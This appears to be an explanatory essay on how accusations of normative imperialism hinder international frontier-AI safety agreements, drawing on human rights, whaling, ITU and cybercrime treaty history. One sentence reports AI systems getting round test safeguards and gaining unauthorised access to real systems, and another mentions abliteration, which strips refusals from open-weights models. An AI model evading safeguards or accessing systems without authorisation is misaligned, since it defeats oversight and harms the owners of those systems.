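# Charges of normative imperialism as an obstacle to international AI safety agreements

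## The charge and the agreements it is aimed at

Normative imperialism means imposing one society's standards on others as if they were universal. In diplomacy, it is mostly an accusation that governments make against proposed international rules they dislike. They object that a rule reflects the values or interests of the states that wrote it, usually Western ones, and that those states are imposing it on everyone else. Governments have raised this objection in negotiations over the internet, the climate and medical research, and they now raise versions of it against common rules for the most capable AI systems.

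A mild version of the charge came up on 23 September 2026, when the UN Security Council met to discuss AI. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the American companies that build the strongest systems, asked governments to set safeguards on the technology, as ABC News reported in *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, agreed with much of this. According to Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, he wanted people to stay in control of AI and to limit how fast its capabilities grow, and he took the calls to slow it down seriously. But he warned, "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping."

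According to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), Dar argued roughly that if a few countries advance while restrictions hold the others back, the gap between them grows, and a safety agenda can become a way of shutting countries out. He held that because everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, "a handful of companies or capitals" should not decide alone how to manage them. He wanted the matter to go to UN forums in which every state takes part.

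Dar was worried about who decides and who gets left behind, and nothing in his argument treats safety as a Western value. A negotiator who replied with proof that Pakistanis also fear runaway AI would be answering an objection Dar had not made. This confusion is common with charges of imperialism, because governments use much the same vocabulary for a dispute over values, resentment at having no part in the drafting, and fear of staying poor, and they do not always say which they mean.

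### Standards, frontier AI and safety commitments

A standard is parochial if it rests on values or circumstances particular to the society that wrote it. A rule that AI systems must never mock a religion would be parochial, as would a rule that they must always be free to mock one. A rule that AI systems must not help a stranger grow a pandemic virus seems much less parochial, because it is hard to name a society that has no reason to want it.

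Parochialism and imperialism don't always occur together. A parochial standard applied only at home imposes on nobody. A government that is handed a finished text and asked to sign may well complain of imposition, even if the standard has support nearly everywhere. So showing that a rule rests on widely shared values answers only part of the charge.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. This definition is awkward to legislate with because a model leaves the frontier when better ones arrive, yet keeps all its abilities, including any dangerous ones. Drafters therefore tend to use thresholds, which are specified abilities that trigger a duty however the model compares with others.

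A frontier AI safety commitment is a promise by states or companies to test, limit, report on or halt frontier AI to prevent severe harm. Such commitments aim to stop models from helping people acquire chemical or biological weapons or mount serious cyberattacks. They also aim to stop models from escaping human oversight, for example by deceiving the people in charge of them or copying themselves. Ministers named the danger of models helping people acquire chemical or biological weapons at a summit in Seoul in 2024, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

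### How states make agreements

International law has no legislature. With few exceptions, a rule binds a state because that state agreed to it, and some forms of agreement commit states to much more than others.

A treaty, which may also be called a convention, protocol, charter or agreement, is a written agreement that is binding under international law. A declaration is a statement of political intention, and a state that ignores one may embarrass itself but breaks no law. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is an example. Its text, which also appears as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), repeatedly uses the verb "commit" but has no ratification clause. Nine companies signed it alongside the leaders of nine countries, which a treaty between states would not have allowed. A declaration is quick to make and can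 include the firms that train the models, but nobody can hold a signatory to it in court.

Treaties move through stages, and an objector can act at each of them:

- Negotiators first adopt a text. Under consensus, the chair declares the text adopted once no delegation formally objects, so a determined minority, sometimes a single state, can hold it up or water it down. Under voting, a majority can adopt the text over opposition. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets two-thirds as the default for an international conference.
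- A state's representative then signs. Signature normally signals an intention to join and obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but it does not yet bind the state to the terms.
- Ratification is the formal consent to be bound. It often needs the approval of a parliament, which may refuse or may never get round to it.
- The treaty enters into force when it meets the condition written into it, usually a certain number of ratifications, and then only for the states that have ratified.

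A majority can therefore outvote a state on an agreement's text but cannot make that state join. The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, mostly issues recommendations. The Security Council can pass resolutions that impose duties on every member, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto them.

On many subjects, it is tolerable for a state to stay out of an agreement. If a country stays out of an agreement on food labels, its own shoppers bear most of the consequences. Frontier AI is different because the harm may spread beyond the developer's country. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio telling the Security Council of a danger that "none can contain alone". Two days earlier, a group of national leaders had pointed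 to AI systems that had recently got round the safeguards on their tests and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Such an intrusion can happen whether or not the victim's government or the developer's has signed an agreement.

An outsider can also undo other states' precautions without building a model from scratch. Some developers publish their models as open weights, so anyone can download the files that make the models work and alter them. One such alteration, abliteration, removes a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and the signatories in Paris acknowledged it as a risk. A state that declines to police these alterations makes every other state's rules less effective.

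This gives the charge of imperialism some bargaining weight, because an agreement protects less if the objector walks away. How much less depends largely on what the objector could build or host.

### Who can build frontier models

Very few countries can train a frontier model, because training one takes enormous quantities of specialised chips, known as compute. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) put the United States at about 75% of the world's AI compute, China at 15% and the European Union at 5%, which left around 5% for the more than 160 other members of the UN. The companies that train the strongest models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American, and their closest competitors are Chinese.

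In an August memo, researchers at Uppsala University (2026) describe an unattractive choice for countries in the middle. They can adopt foreign AI systems and depend on whichever state controls them, or hold back and risk falling permanently behind, economically and militarily. The memo adds that a country that adopts foreign AI also gives up control over the values built into it. Such a country may already be importing other people's norms through these products, and refusing to sign a safety agreement would not prevent that.

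The proposed way out, still only a proposal at the end of 2026, is for mid-sized economies to pool resources. According to the full report, *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), these economies together could probably gather enough compute to produce frontier models within a few years, and 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The report also acknowledges that keeping up as the frontier advances would probably take significantly more investment.

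So a rule on testing or halting frontier models would, for now, directly bind a handful of companies in two countries. This weakens the complaint of imposition, since Bangladesh or Barbados could endorse such a rule without giving up anything it currently does. It also explains Dar's unease, because a limit that doesn't affect a country today may apply once that country, or a partnership it has joined, is ready to build a frontier model, and by then the present leaders will have theirs. Restrictions on access to chips or finished models would affect such countries much sooner.

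### The instruments so far

No single body governs frontier AI. The main efforts are these:

- AI summits: the United Kingdom, South Korea, France and India have hosted them in turn since 2023, and Switzerland will host another in Geneva in June 2027. They end in voluntary statements.
- Company commitments: 16 companies, from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East among other places, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024, and leading developers undertook to publish how they would measure the risks of their models.
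- The Hiroshima AI Process: the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has a set of voluntary principles and a code of conduct for generative AI.
- The network of government AI safety institutes: these are state bodies that test models, and their network now goes by the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.
- The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance: the General Assembly created both in August 2025, according to a United Nations transcript, and the Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026.
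- China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO): 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).
- The leaders' call of September 2026: 22 leaders put their names to the Office of the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland and Norway launched.
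- The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026, which covers testing, incident reporting and the means to shut models down.

The forums differ in which countries can take part. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* is open to every country, and the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the inclusiveness that makes the Dialogue legitimate also makes agreement on substance harder. The Paris text, which involved nine governments, was more detailed.

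They also differ in legal form. WAICO's founding agreement is the only treaty among them, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). It sets up an organisation for cooperation on AI, and Xinhua listed its aims as AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", which is broad enough for almost any government to accept. The more specific texts on frontier models are all voluntary. The United States signed the Seoul ministers' statement in 2024, while China took part in the talks but did not sign. Neither government signed the September call or the Paris Declaration. The two states with about nine-tenths of the compute have therefore not joined the most recent promises about how to use it, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed in Paris.

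### The West, the Global South and the G77

Accounts of these disputes rely on three labels. "The West" usually means the United States, Canada, most of Europe, Australia and New Zealand, and speakers often add Japan or South Korea when discussing alliances. "The Global South" loosely means the poorer and formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. It has no membership list, and much of it lies north of the equator. The Group of 77 (G77) is an organisation, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN. It began with 77 members in 1964, now has more than 130, and often issues joint positions with China.

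Each label covers governments that disagree about AI. At the Security Council meeting where Dar spoke, the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wanted a single set of global standards for safe AI development. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any "new global governance structure". The most powerful Western state was against binding frontier rules, which complicates describing them as a Western project.

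The G77 was also divided. Leaders or foreign ministers from five of its members, Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, signed the September call. Three days after the call was launched, Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, told the General Assembly that his country refused "to surrender our technological future to paranoia", although Nigeria had signed the Seoul statement on severe risks two years before. The rival initiatives also share supporters, since Kazakhstan is a founding member of WAICO and its president signed the Finnish and Norwegian call.

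China fits the labels worst. At the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned of unnamed powers seeking "digital hegemony" and defended every country's right to choose its own AI technology, in language close to that of many G77 governments. But China is also one of the two countries whose companies a frontier rule would bind first, so China and Pakistan can object in the same words even though the rule would affect them very differently.

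## Finding out what the objector objects to

To answer a charge of normative imperialism, a negotiator has to work out which complaints are behind it. Nearly every such charge is some mixture of five complaints, and each calls for a different concession.

| Complaint | What the objector holds | Typical sentence | Concession that would meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The standard rests on values the objector does not share | "Our society does not rank the individual above the community." | Change the rule, or let each party accept it for its own reasons |
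| Authorship | The objector had no part in writing the standard | "You wrote this and handed it to us to sign." | Reopen the text and give the objector a say in it |
| Distribution | The standard preserves the lead or wealth of those who wrote it | "You got rich without this rule and want it now that we are catching up." | Money, technology, access or later deadlines |
| Double standard | The authors do not apply the standard to themselves | "Your own companies do this every day." | The authors comply first and accept the same inspection |
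| Scope | The standard addresses the authors' worries and leaves out the objector's | "You regulate what frightens you and ignore what is hurting us." | Add the missing subject, with duties as firm as the rest |

A concession that answers one grievance rarely answers another. A government that resents being left out of the drafting may see a development fund as a bribe. The worst error is probably to mistake some other grievance for an objection to the rule's content, because the drafters then weaken the rule for everyone and the objector is still unhappy.

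Unequal authorship can be harder to fix than it looks. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which deals with people who work with AI, lists unequal participation as a problem separate from mismatched values. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) goes further and argues that colonial history disrupted the concepts some peoples would use to make a moral case. On that view, a delegation can have a seat and a vote and still argue at a disadvantage, so regional perspectives need to shape the draft from the start.

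### Fifty years of argument over human rights

Human rights make a good example because the objectors wrote down their objections. In 1947 a UN commission under Eleanor Roosevelt was preparing a declaration of rights, and UNESCO, the UN's new cultural agency, was surveying opinion around the world. The anthropologist Melville Herskovits wrote a response, according to the American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020), and the association's board submitted it to the commission as a *Statement on Human Rights* (1947).

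The board asked how a declaration could apply to all human beings without merely stating the values of Western Europe and America. That is a complaint about content, as is the board's principle that "standards and values are relative to the culture from which they derive". But much of the statement is about other things. The board recalled that talk of the "white man's burden" had been used to excuse economic exploitation and to deny millions of people control of their own affairs, a complaint about both distribution and authorship. It noted that slave-owners had written the American Declaration of Independence, a complaint about double standards. It also thought that a document about individuals would leave out the groups they belong to, a complaint about scope. The board asked the drafters to add a statement of people's right to live by their own traditions, which they could have done without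 deleting any rights.

No similar concession would meet the principle about relative values. If a standard loses force elsewhere to the extent that it grew out of one culture, redrafting can't fix it, because every draft grows out of some culture. The board did not apply this principle consistently. On the last page of its statement, it suggested that a people's own deeper values could restrain a government that oppressed them or attacked its neighbours. It also took the worldwide welcome for the Atlantic Charter, the British and American statement of aims from 1941, as evidence that people of very different cultures want freedom. In 1999 the American Anthropological Association took the Universal Declaration as its baseline and asked for a wider definition of rights, so its remaining objection was mostly about scope. Its human rights committee kept some of the old suspicion, and the *Third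 AAA Declaration on Human Rights* (2015) contrasted respect for human differences with "the abstract legal uniformity of Western tradition".

The drafting of the Universal Declaration was less Western than the board had feared. The commission's vice-chair was P. C. Chang, a Chinese philosopher and playwright, and its rapporteur was Charles Malik, a Lebanese philosopher. Hansa Mehta, an Indian campaigner for independence and women's rights, got "all men" in an earlier draft of the first article changed to "all human beings". Chang wanted to keep God and nature out of the text so that people of different traditions could accept it on their own grounds. This was an early attempt at what John Rawls later called an overlapping consensus. Chang also pressed for the Confucian idea of *ren*, roughly fellow feeling, which became "conscience" in the English text.

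The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 10 December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with 8 abstentions. Saudi Arabia objected to the content of the articles on marriage and on changing one's religion. The Soviet Union and its allies, which accounted for six of the abstentions, objected largely to the declaration's scope, because they thought it did too little for economic and social rights and for national sovereignty. South Africa, which was then building apartheid, objected to the breadth of the rights in the text. This also sounds like an objection to content, but most South Africans had no vote, so it would be strange to treat their government's view as an expression of their culture.

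The complaint about authorship holds up better. The UN had 58 members, only four of them in Africa, and much of the world's population still lived under colonial rule with no delegate of its own. Critics add that Chang and Malik earned their doctorates at Columbia and Harvard. This weakens the claim that they brought a wholly outside view, although studying in New York did not make Chang any less Chinese.

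The dispute came back in 1993, when governments were preparing for a world conference on human rights in Vienna. The Independent counted 49 Asia-Pacific countries at the preparatory meeting in Bangkok. China, Singapore, Indonesia and Malaysia were prominent among those arguing that human rights had to take account of Asia's circumstances. This position became known as "Asian values" and held that Asian societies prize order and community above individual liberty. The ministers agreed a text, the United Nations' *Final Declaration of the Regional Meeting for Asia* (1993), or Bangkok Declaration. Sorting its complaints into the five kinds and comparing it with the United Nations' *Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action* (1993) shows that it is mostly about matters other than content, though people tend to remember it as a content complaint.

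| Complaint | What Asian ministers wrote at Bangkok | What governments agreed at Vienna |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Rights are universal in nature, but account must be taken of regional particularities and of historical, cultural and religious backgrounds | Particularities matter, but every state has a duty to protect all rights whatever its system |
| Authorship | The UN system should be more democratic, with more staff from developing countries in its human rights office | The conference took the three regional declarations into account |
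| Distribution | Donors should not attach human rights conditions to aid, and the right to development is inalienable | The right to development is inalienable, rights work should come "without conditions attached", and poor countries need debt relief |
| Double standard | Governments should stop applying human rights selectively | All rights deserve fair and equal treatment "on the same footing" |
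| Scope | Existing machinery deals mainly with one category of rights | All rights are indivisible and deserve "the same emphasis" |

Paragraph 5 of the Vienna text is the most direct response to Bangkok. It keeps the Bangkok language about particularities almost word for word but moves it into a subordinate clause. The main clause gives states the duty to protect all human rights "regardless of their political, economic and cultural systems". Paragraph 10 affirms the right to development but adds that a lack of development does not justify curtailing other rights.

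The 171 states that adopted this by consensus included the governments that had met in Bangkok. Perhaps the content had never been their main concern, or perhaps the wording let each government read it as it liked. Pat Walsh, who attended the Bangkok meetings for an Australian aid council, had worried about such vagueness before Vienna. In his *Report on the Bangkok Preparatory Meetings* (1993) he called the Asian text "more a manifesto about states rights than human rights". But the sentence on development is hard to read as vague, and it went against what some Asian governments had been arguing.

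Amartya Sen, the Indian economist and philosopher, answered the content claim in a 1997 lecture, *Human Rights and Asian Values*. He pointed out that Asia has about 60% of the world's people and that no single set of values covers them. The emperor Ashoka urged tolerance in India in the third century BC, and Akbar did so in the 1590s, while the Inquisition was still active in Europe. Confucius advised a man serving a prince to tell him the truth even if it gave offence. Sen thought Plato and Aquinas were no less authoritarian than Confucius. The belief that everyone is entitled to freedom is recent everywhere, he argued, and governments that appealed to Asian values had chosen one part of a varied tradition. He also saw little general evidence that repression speeds up economic growth.

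Sen's history shows that liberty has Asian roots, but it would take surveys and elections to show how many Asians in 1997 wanted more of it. Citing that history would not have answered Thailand's ambassador either. He had told the Bangkok meeting that human rights conditions on aid amounted to protectionism and deepened poor countries' debts, which is a complaint about distribution.

### The argument from origin

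Most versions of the charge include the argument that the standard came from the West and so does not bind the objector. This argument is usually made in a single sentence, but it needs two more premises.

1. People in the West wrote the standard.
2. A standard that people in one culture write expresses values particular to that culture.
3. A standard that expresses one culture's particular values binds only that culture.
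4. So the standard does not bind us.

The first premise is a historical claim, and it is only partly true of human rights. The second fails in many cases, because people in one place can be the first to write down something that people everywhere have reason to want. Europeans got their numerals from India by way of the Arab world, and the numerals' foreign origin did not make them less useful.

The third premise would seriously weaken the objector's own position. The Bangkok ministers relied on national sovereignty and non-interference, doctrines that historians usually trace to early modern Europe. If Western origin released Asian governments from human rights, it would also release Western governments from respecting Asian sovereignty. The word "bind" in the premise is also ambiguous. If it means legally bind, then whether a text binds a state depends on whether the state ratified it,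 not on where the text came from.

Anyone who infers the conclusion from the first premise alone commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin. Defenders of human rights can commit it too, because Chang's part in the drafting no more makes a right universal than a Western author makes it parochial. His participation answers only a complaint about authorship.

Even so, a proposal's origin can be evidence about its quality. A drug trial isn't wrong because the manufacturer paid for it, but the funding is a reason to check it more carefully. Authors who all come from similar places tend to notice the harms they are exposed to, assume that other countries have institutions like theirs, and underrate costs that fall on others. A better argument would be that a narrow group wrote the proposal, narrow groups often miss what matters to outsiders, and no outsider has yet examined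 it, so we should examine it before accepting it. That conclusion is weaker but much harder to dismiss, and examining the proposal can settle whether the concern is justified.

How much suspicion a standard deserves depends largely on whom it restrains, and one that mainly restrains its own authors deserves less than one that mainly restrains others. For example, the United States, Britain and Australia had all given up whaling and come to oppose it by the time the International Whaling Commission, which regulates whaling, voted to ban commercial whaling in 1982, so the ban required little change from them.

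### Mutua's critique

Makau Mutua, a Kenyan-born legal scholar, made a version of the charge that does not depend on where the norms came from. In *Savages, Victims, and Saviors* (2001), he argued that human rights work repeatedly assigns the same three roles. The savage is usually a non-Western state, or the culture thought to stand behind it. The victim is helpless and often nameless. The saviours are the UN, Western governments and Western charities. Missionaries and colonial officials had assigned much the same roles. Mutua added that the movement presents itself as above politics while steering countries towards liberal democracy.

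Mutua's argument would hold even if everyone agreed on every right in the text. He was not defending abusive governments or claiming that rights are worthless. If everyone on earth condemned torture, it would still matter whether the inspectors always came from rich countries and always inspected poor ones, and whether a rich country's own conduct ever came up. The philosopher Alison Jaggar made a related point about women's rights in *Saving Amina* (2005), arguing that Western critics of other cultures pay too little attention to the Western-dominated economic order, which helps keep women in the poverty that exposes them to unjust customs.

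Some of the record does not fit the three parts. Black South Africans, the victims of apartheid, led the struggle against it and asked outsiders for sanctions. International rights groups also report on American prisons and European border forces. Mutua can fairly reply that the largest of these groups still have their headquarters in cities such as London and New York. Of the five complaints, his critique mostly makes those about double standards and authorship. A preamble praising cultural diversity would not answer it, but letting inspectors from Kenya or India into an American AI laboratory would come closer.

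### Sincere and tactical objections

An objection is tactical when a government uses it to block or delay a rule it dislikes for some other reason. In *Cultural Differences as Excuses* (2020), a paper on AI, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong described two ways "malignant actors" can use culture for this purpose. They can claim that the local culture lacks a value, for instance that people there do not care about privacy, or that it holds a conflicting one, for instance that state intervention is good. Both are content complaints, and they are attractive because outsiders struggle to check a claim about a nation's culture and making one commits a government to very little. Even so, Wong thought that supporters of a human rights approach to AI had neglected culture, and that their approach was incomplete without an account of it.

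Three tests help to tell sincere objections from tactical ones, and each can mislead.

One test is to offer the concession that matches the objection and see whether the objection survives. Although the 1993 Vienna Declaration touched on all five complaints, Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, was still calling for a revision of the Universal Declaration in 1997. His persistence looks tactical, but an objection may also survive because the objector doubts that the concession will be honoured, or had a second complaint all along. The whaling states had reason for such doubt. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) recount in *Things We Lost in the Fire* that supporters presented the 1982 ban as a temporary measure while scientists estimated how many whales were left. When scientists later judged that some populations, such as minke whales, were not endangered, the anti-whaling states blocked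 or delayed proposals to relax the ban. The test can also fail the other way, because a government that wanted money from the start will drop its cultural objection as soon as the money arrives.

Another test is whether the objector's own public or dissidents share the objection. In Bangkok, they mostly did not share it. More than 100 non-governmental organisations from the region attended the governments' meeting, and Walsh reports that the organisations' declaration described universal standards as "rooted in many cultures" and refused to tolerate customs that violate women's rights. The legal scholar Cao notes that people often invoke "tradition" and "culture" to defend practices that deny women freedom, so the women affected are an obvious group to ask.

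Activists are a self-selected group, and negotiators can easily find dissidents who agree with them. Frightened people may also keep quiet. And the public may share a government's complaint but reject how the government uses it. Cecilia Jimenez, of a Philippine human rights alliance, told the Bangkok meeting that she completely agreed development was a human right, but that governments were using it to justify restricting trade unions. HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Our Common Humanity* (1998), a "peoples' charter" by Asian activists, likewise condemned both colonial abuses and present-day exploitation. The dispute itself can even produce public support. Support for whaling grew in Norway, Iceland and Japan during the 1990s, partly in reaction to American threats of sanctions and campaigners' attacks on whaling ships, while people in Norway and Japan were eating less whale meat.

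It also helps to ask whether the objector accepts the same rule elsewhere. The United Nations text from Bangkok insists on non-interference in states' internal affairs, but it also calls for effective international measures to monitor human rights under foreign occupation and demands an end to violations in the occupied Arab territories. So the ministers had no objection to outside scrutiny as such. They could seriously reply that the cases differ because people under occupation have no government of their own to protect them. Aid conditions show a different weakness in the test. Japan was the one Asian government to tell the meeting, twice, that it would consider human rights when giving aid. It was also the world's largest donor, so it gave up nothing by being consistent, just as the recipients served their own interests by objecting.

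### Disputing a rule and disputing its use

A government may dispute whether a rule is right at all, or only whether it covers a particular case and what it requires there. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann call the first a dispute over validity and the second a dispute over application. They argue that disputes over application are normal and often strengthen a rule by making it more precise, while disputes over validity tend to gradually weaken it.

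Their example of a healthy dispute concerns the "responsibility to protect", a principle endorsed by a UN summit in 2005. It holds that other states should step in when a government fails to protect its people from genocide and similar crimes. In 2008, after a cyclone struck Myanmar and its military rulers turned away foreign help, France's foreign minister wanted to invoke the principle. Other governments could disagree without denying that states owe their people protection, and the argument established that the principle does not generally cover natural disasters unless the government is itself responsible for mass harm.

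The whaling dispute moved the other way, from how the ban applied to who was entitled to tell others what to eat. For years governments argued about exemptions, such as how much hunting counted as scientific research, and Japan worked hard to present its whaling as legal. During the 1990s more governments began to reject the ban itself, and some Caribbean and African states with little interest in whaling joined them, citing food security and resistance to former colonial powers. In 2006 the pro-whaling side passed a resolution against the ban, though it lacked the three-quarters majority needed to lift it. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann attribute the shift to pressure from campaigners and the United States, which the whaling states found hypocritical, and to the lack of any body within the International Whaling Commission that could rule on disputed points.

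Later research supports part of this explanation. *International Norm Disputes* (2023), by Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, compares four contemporary disputes with two historical ones, over privateering and the slave trade. In the contemporary cases, governments went on to attack a rule's validity when they thought the procedures of international institutions were unfair. In the historical cases, the relative power of the challengers mattered more. If negotiators leave a complaint about who wrote a rule or about double standards unanswered, it can therefore become a complaint about the rule's content, and an objection that began as a tactic may become sincere.

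The distinction between validity and application can also mislead. The Bangkok ministers affirmed that rights are universal and asked only that governments bear local conditions in mind, which on its face is a point about application. Walsh read the same paragraphs as a list of escape clauses. An exception that every government can invoke at will undoes a rule as surely as open rejection, so it matters who decides when the exception applies. The International Court of Justice eventually reviewed Japan's use of the scientific whaling exception, and ruled in 2014 that its Antarctic hunt did not qualify as scientific research. Japan redesigned the programme and carried on, then left the whaling commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

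## Internet governance: the Dubai treaty and the two cybercrime conventions

Governments argued over imposed communications standards long before the internet. In the 1970s four news agencies, Associated Press, United Press International, Reuters and Agence France-Presse, supplied most of the foreign news in the world's papers. Newly independent states complained that even the news they read about their neighbours was written for readers in New York, London or Paris. At UNESCO they called for a New World Information and Communication Order, with a more balanced flow of news and help to build their own media. In 1980 a UNESCO commission under Seán MacBride, a former Irish foreign minister, criticised both censorship and the concentration of the media in a few hands.

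These were mainly complaints about distribution and authorship, but American and British critics saw a threat to press freedom. They had some reason to, since the Soviet Union and other governments that controlled their own press were among the keenest supporters. The United States, which provided a quarter of UNESCO's budget, left at the end of 1984, and Britain left a year later. Both also blamed mismanagement. By the end of the decade UNESCO had dropped the new order, and its supporters got a small fund for training and equipment but no binding rules.

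### Two weeks in Dubai

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency that coordinates telephone networks and radio frequencies. In 1988 its members agreed on a treaty, the International Telecommunication Regulations, covering how their networks connect and how operators settle bills. In December 2012 delegates from 151 states met in Dubai to update it. According to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai*, they brought 1,275 proposals, and much of what they agreed on caused little trouble, including clearer roaming charges and help for landlocked countries to get broadband.

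The dispute was over the internet, which hardly anyone used in 1988. Engineers, companies, charities and governments ran it jointly through various bodies, an arrangement supporters call the multi-stakeholder model. One of those bodies, ICANN, which coordinates domain names, still worked under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted governments to have a larger role through the ITU. Terry Kramer, the head of the American delegation, said the United States had "not come to this conference in anticipation of a discussion on the internet" (Ermert, 2012, *WCIT Split After Split "Vote" On Internet Governance Resolution*).

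The conference chair, Mohamed Al-Ghanim of the United Arab Emirates, put together a package of compromises. He kept the word "internet" out of the treaty and moved it to a nonbinding resolution. The package included vague articles on network security and spam for governments that wanted rules on them. To address other governments' fears of censorship, it also included a clause excluding the content of messages from the treaty and a sentence in the preamble committing states to apply the rules "in a manner that respects and upholds their human rights obligations".

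This did not satisfy the Americans and their allies. They thought the spam article contradicted the clause on content, because identifying spam requires looking at what a message contains. They also worried that governments would cite "network security" to justify surveillance.

Agreement on the package broke down on 13 December. At about 1:30 a.m., Al-Ghanim asked delegations to raise their name plates so he could get a sense of the room, then declared the internet resolution adopted. The ITU normally works by consensus, and its secretary-general, Hamadoun Touré, had promised that it would do so in Dubai. New Zealand, Sweden and Spain objected. According to *WCIT* (2012), an account by the European digital rights network EDRi, Al-Ghanim described the show of name plates as "taking the temperature of the room". EDRi adds that this later turned out to be a common ITU way of finding consensus,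 but many delegates in Dubai did not know that.

The delegates later discussed the human rights sentence. Several thought it incomplete and proposed adding that all member states have a right of access to international telecommunication networks and services. Opponents answered that "human rights are for individuals, not for States", and that a telecommunications conference was the wrong place to invent new ones. After a long debate, Iran called for a vote. The amendment passed by 77 votes to 33, with 8 abstentions, and went into the preamble as a separate sentence recognising member states' right of access to international telecommunication services.

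On 14 December, 89 of the 144 eligible delegations signed the treaty. The 55 that did not included the United States, Japan and the members of the European Union, but also Kenya, Costa Rica and Colombia. Brazil, Mexico and South Korea signed. Touré pointed out that the signatories represented most of the world's people and the great majority of those still offline. The countries that did not sign continued under the 1988 rules.

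### The access clause and sanctions

Sanctions are the most likely explanation for the access amendment, although it did not mention them. In 2012 the United States had broad sanctions on Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, and American companies blocked software downloads and online services there to comply. Since 2008 a resolution of the ITU's standards assembly had asked states to avoid unilateral or discriminatory measures that could cut another member off from public internet sites, and the assembly renewed it in Dubai just before the treaty conference. Iran, which called the vote, had an obvious interest in the outcome. EDRi, without naming sanctions, described opponents' worry that a government might use the new right to force companies to serve organisations and territories they did not want to serve.

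The clause could have had little legal effect, because it was in the preamble and recognised a right without imposing a duty on anyone. A sanctioned government could have quoted it in a speech but would have found little other use for it.

Western delegations were right that human rights belong to individuals, but their reply also failed to address part of the grievance. Most of the blocked downloads were by individuals, such as a student in Khartoum who could not install a programming tool. If the sponsors had proposed a right of people to use telecommunications without discrimination by nationality, Western delegations would have found it much harder to object on principle. The sponsors may not have wanted that wording, because it would also have protected the student from the Sudanese government.

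### How much of the split concerned values

The dispute over the Dubai treaty was partly about values. Western governments and campaigners thought the articles on security and spam would help governments justify censorship, and governments do disagree about how far a state may control what its citizens read. But the delegates accepted the treaty's human rights sentence without a vote, and the amendment only added to it.

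The best evidence on this point is the EDRi account, written by a lawyer at Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression. She judged the chair's package "just about acceptable" as a compromise, though it fell well below international standards. She objected most to the access clause and to the internet resolution, which she thought the process had tainted. If a specialist in censorship could have accepted the wording on values, it is hard to believe that this wording alone drove 55 delegations away.

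Control of the internet was probably the largest issue. Kramer objected to discussing the internet at the ITU at all, so redrafting the spam article would not have satisfied him. The United States already had the arrangement it wanted, with American companies running many of the biggest services, so it lost nothing by refusing. Many of those who signed cared most about access, meaning getting people online and keeping them there. Procedural objections gave undecided governments a respectable reason not to sign. The split was not simply between the West and everyone else, since Kenya and Colombia refused and South Korea signed.

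### The Budapest Convention

Cybercrime allows a cleaner comparison, because two treaties cover much the same ground and very different groups wrote them.

The older of the two cybercrime conventions is the Convention on Cybercrime, or Budapest Convention. The members of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, negotiated it with Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States. It opened for signature in Budapest in November 2001. Its parties must outlaw breaking into computers, interfering with data, computer fraud and child abuse images. They must also let their police preserve, search and intercept data, and help one another obtain electronic evidence of any crime.

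India declined to join the Budapest Convention. According to EU Cyber Direct, a European project on cyber diplomacy, India called the treaty discriminatory because it had no part in the drafting. Kovacs, in *India and the Budapest Convention*, doubted that this was the real reason. In 2012 India ratified a convention on tax cooperation that the Council of Europe and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had written without it in the 1980s. India also brought its cybercrime law largely into line with Budapest in 2008. Kovacs concluded that India's complaint about the drafting stood for objections to what the treaty included and omitted.

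Kovacs found several of these. Terrorism was India's main worry online, and the Budapest Convention's list of crimes leaves it out. The treaty also lets a government refuse to help when it thinks its essential interests are at stake, which made the promise of cooperation seem weak. And Article 32(b) allows police to obtain data stored in another member country without asking its government, if a person with lawful authority over the data agrees. She imagined a hostile state claiming that someone in India had used a computer for a crime and that the computer's owner had agreed to a search, which could then go ahead without the Indian police knowing.

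The tax comparison is less damaging to India than it looks. The tax convention opened to outsiders in 2010 at the request of the G20, which includes India. India had therefore helped decide that the tax treaty should become global, whereas it was only invited to join the Budapest Convention.

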